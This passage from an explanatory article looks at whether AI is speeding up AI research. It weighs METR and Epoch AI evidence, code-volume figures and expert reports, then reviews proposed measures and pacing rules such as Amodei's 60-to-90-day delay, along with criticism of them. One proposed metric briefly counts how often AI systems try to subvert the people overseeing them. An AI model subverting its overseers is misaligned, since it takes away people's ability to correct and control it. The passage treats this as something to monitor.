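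The estimate is very uncertain, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

A doubled rate doesn't contradict the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop below the threshold can still speed up research. Benchmark scores can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. One successful new training method can raise the trend without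 any feedback loop. METR also thinks other factors probably played a larger part in the late-2025 acceleration.

The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to research speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while the rest of the work stayed the same, the researcher would finish projects only 1.8 times as fast. Code can also grow faster than useful results. One commenter discussing a post by Thomas Kwa of METR explains that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the share of good ideas stays about the same. Employees' own estimates of their productivity gains are also hard to interpret, and range from 1.4-fold to about fourfold in the surveys that Cunningham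 and colleagues list.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than additional compute to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they have probably underestimated how much the algorithms improved, which would strengthen the case that automated algorithm discovery could greatly speed up its own progress.

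Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories use large amounts of it in the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If they stopped adding computers, training runs would stop growing and the discovery of new algorithms might slow too. Algorithms contribute most to progress, but that doesn't show that progress could continue without more hardware.

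### Proposed responses

In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop. Participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible but disagreed about how likely it was. Some expected AI to automate more and more tasks until progress exploded. Others expected the remaining human tasks to limit the pace, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't do.

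New data may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain results that seem to count against it. People who expect rapid progress can treat a weakness as a temporary software problem, and those who expect slow progress can say AI has automated only the easy tasks. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting better indicators, such as how companies divide their research spending, how large a task they delegate to AI, and how long they use new models internally before releasing them. Most of this information is currently public only when companies choose to share it.

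Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes important decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them. They want companies to track whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute.

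Another proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is for laboratories to agree on capability limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning. A search that found a better reinforcement learning algorithm could therefore make models much more capable without changing their pretraining loss.

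In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would give people more time to examine the model first. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training, but not a general pause.

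David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Critics had objected similarly to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site cnBeta (2026), they argued that companies with plenty of money, computing power and lawyers could comply with strict rules more easily than small competitors and open-source projects. This objection could be correct even if the risks are real, because it concerns who would benefit from the rules.

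Regulators would also have difficulty defining a "much stronger" model and deciding which uses count as helping to build the next one, since engineers use AI for everything from fixing small bugs to designing experiments. Lorica raises the related question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. The delay might slow progress less than its length suggests, because the previous model could keep helping with research during the wait. It would have the largest effect if each new model greatly sped up research, but a company would then also lose the most by waiting while its competitors did not.
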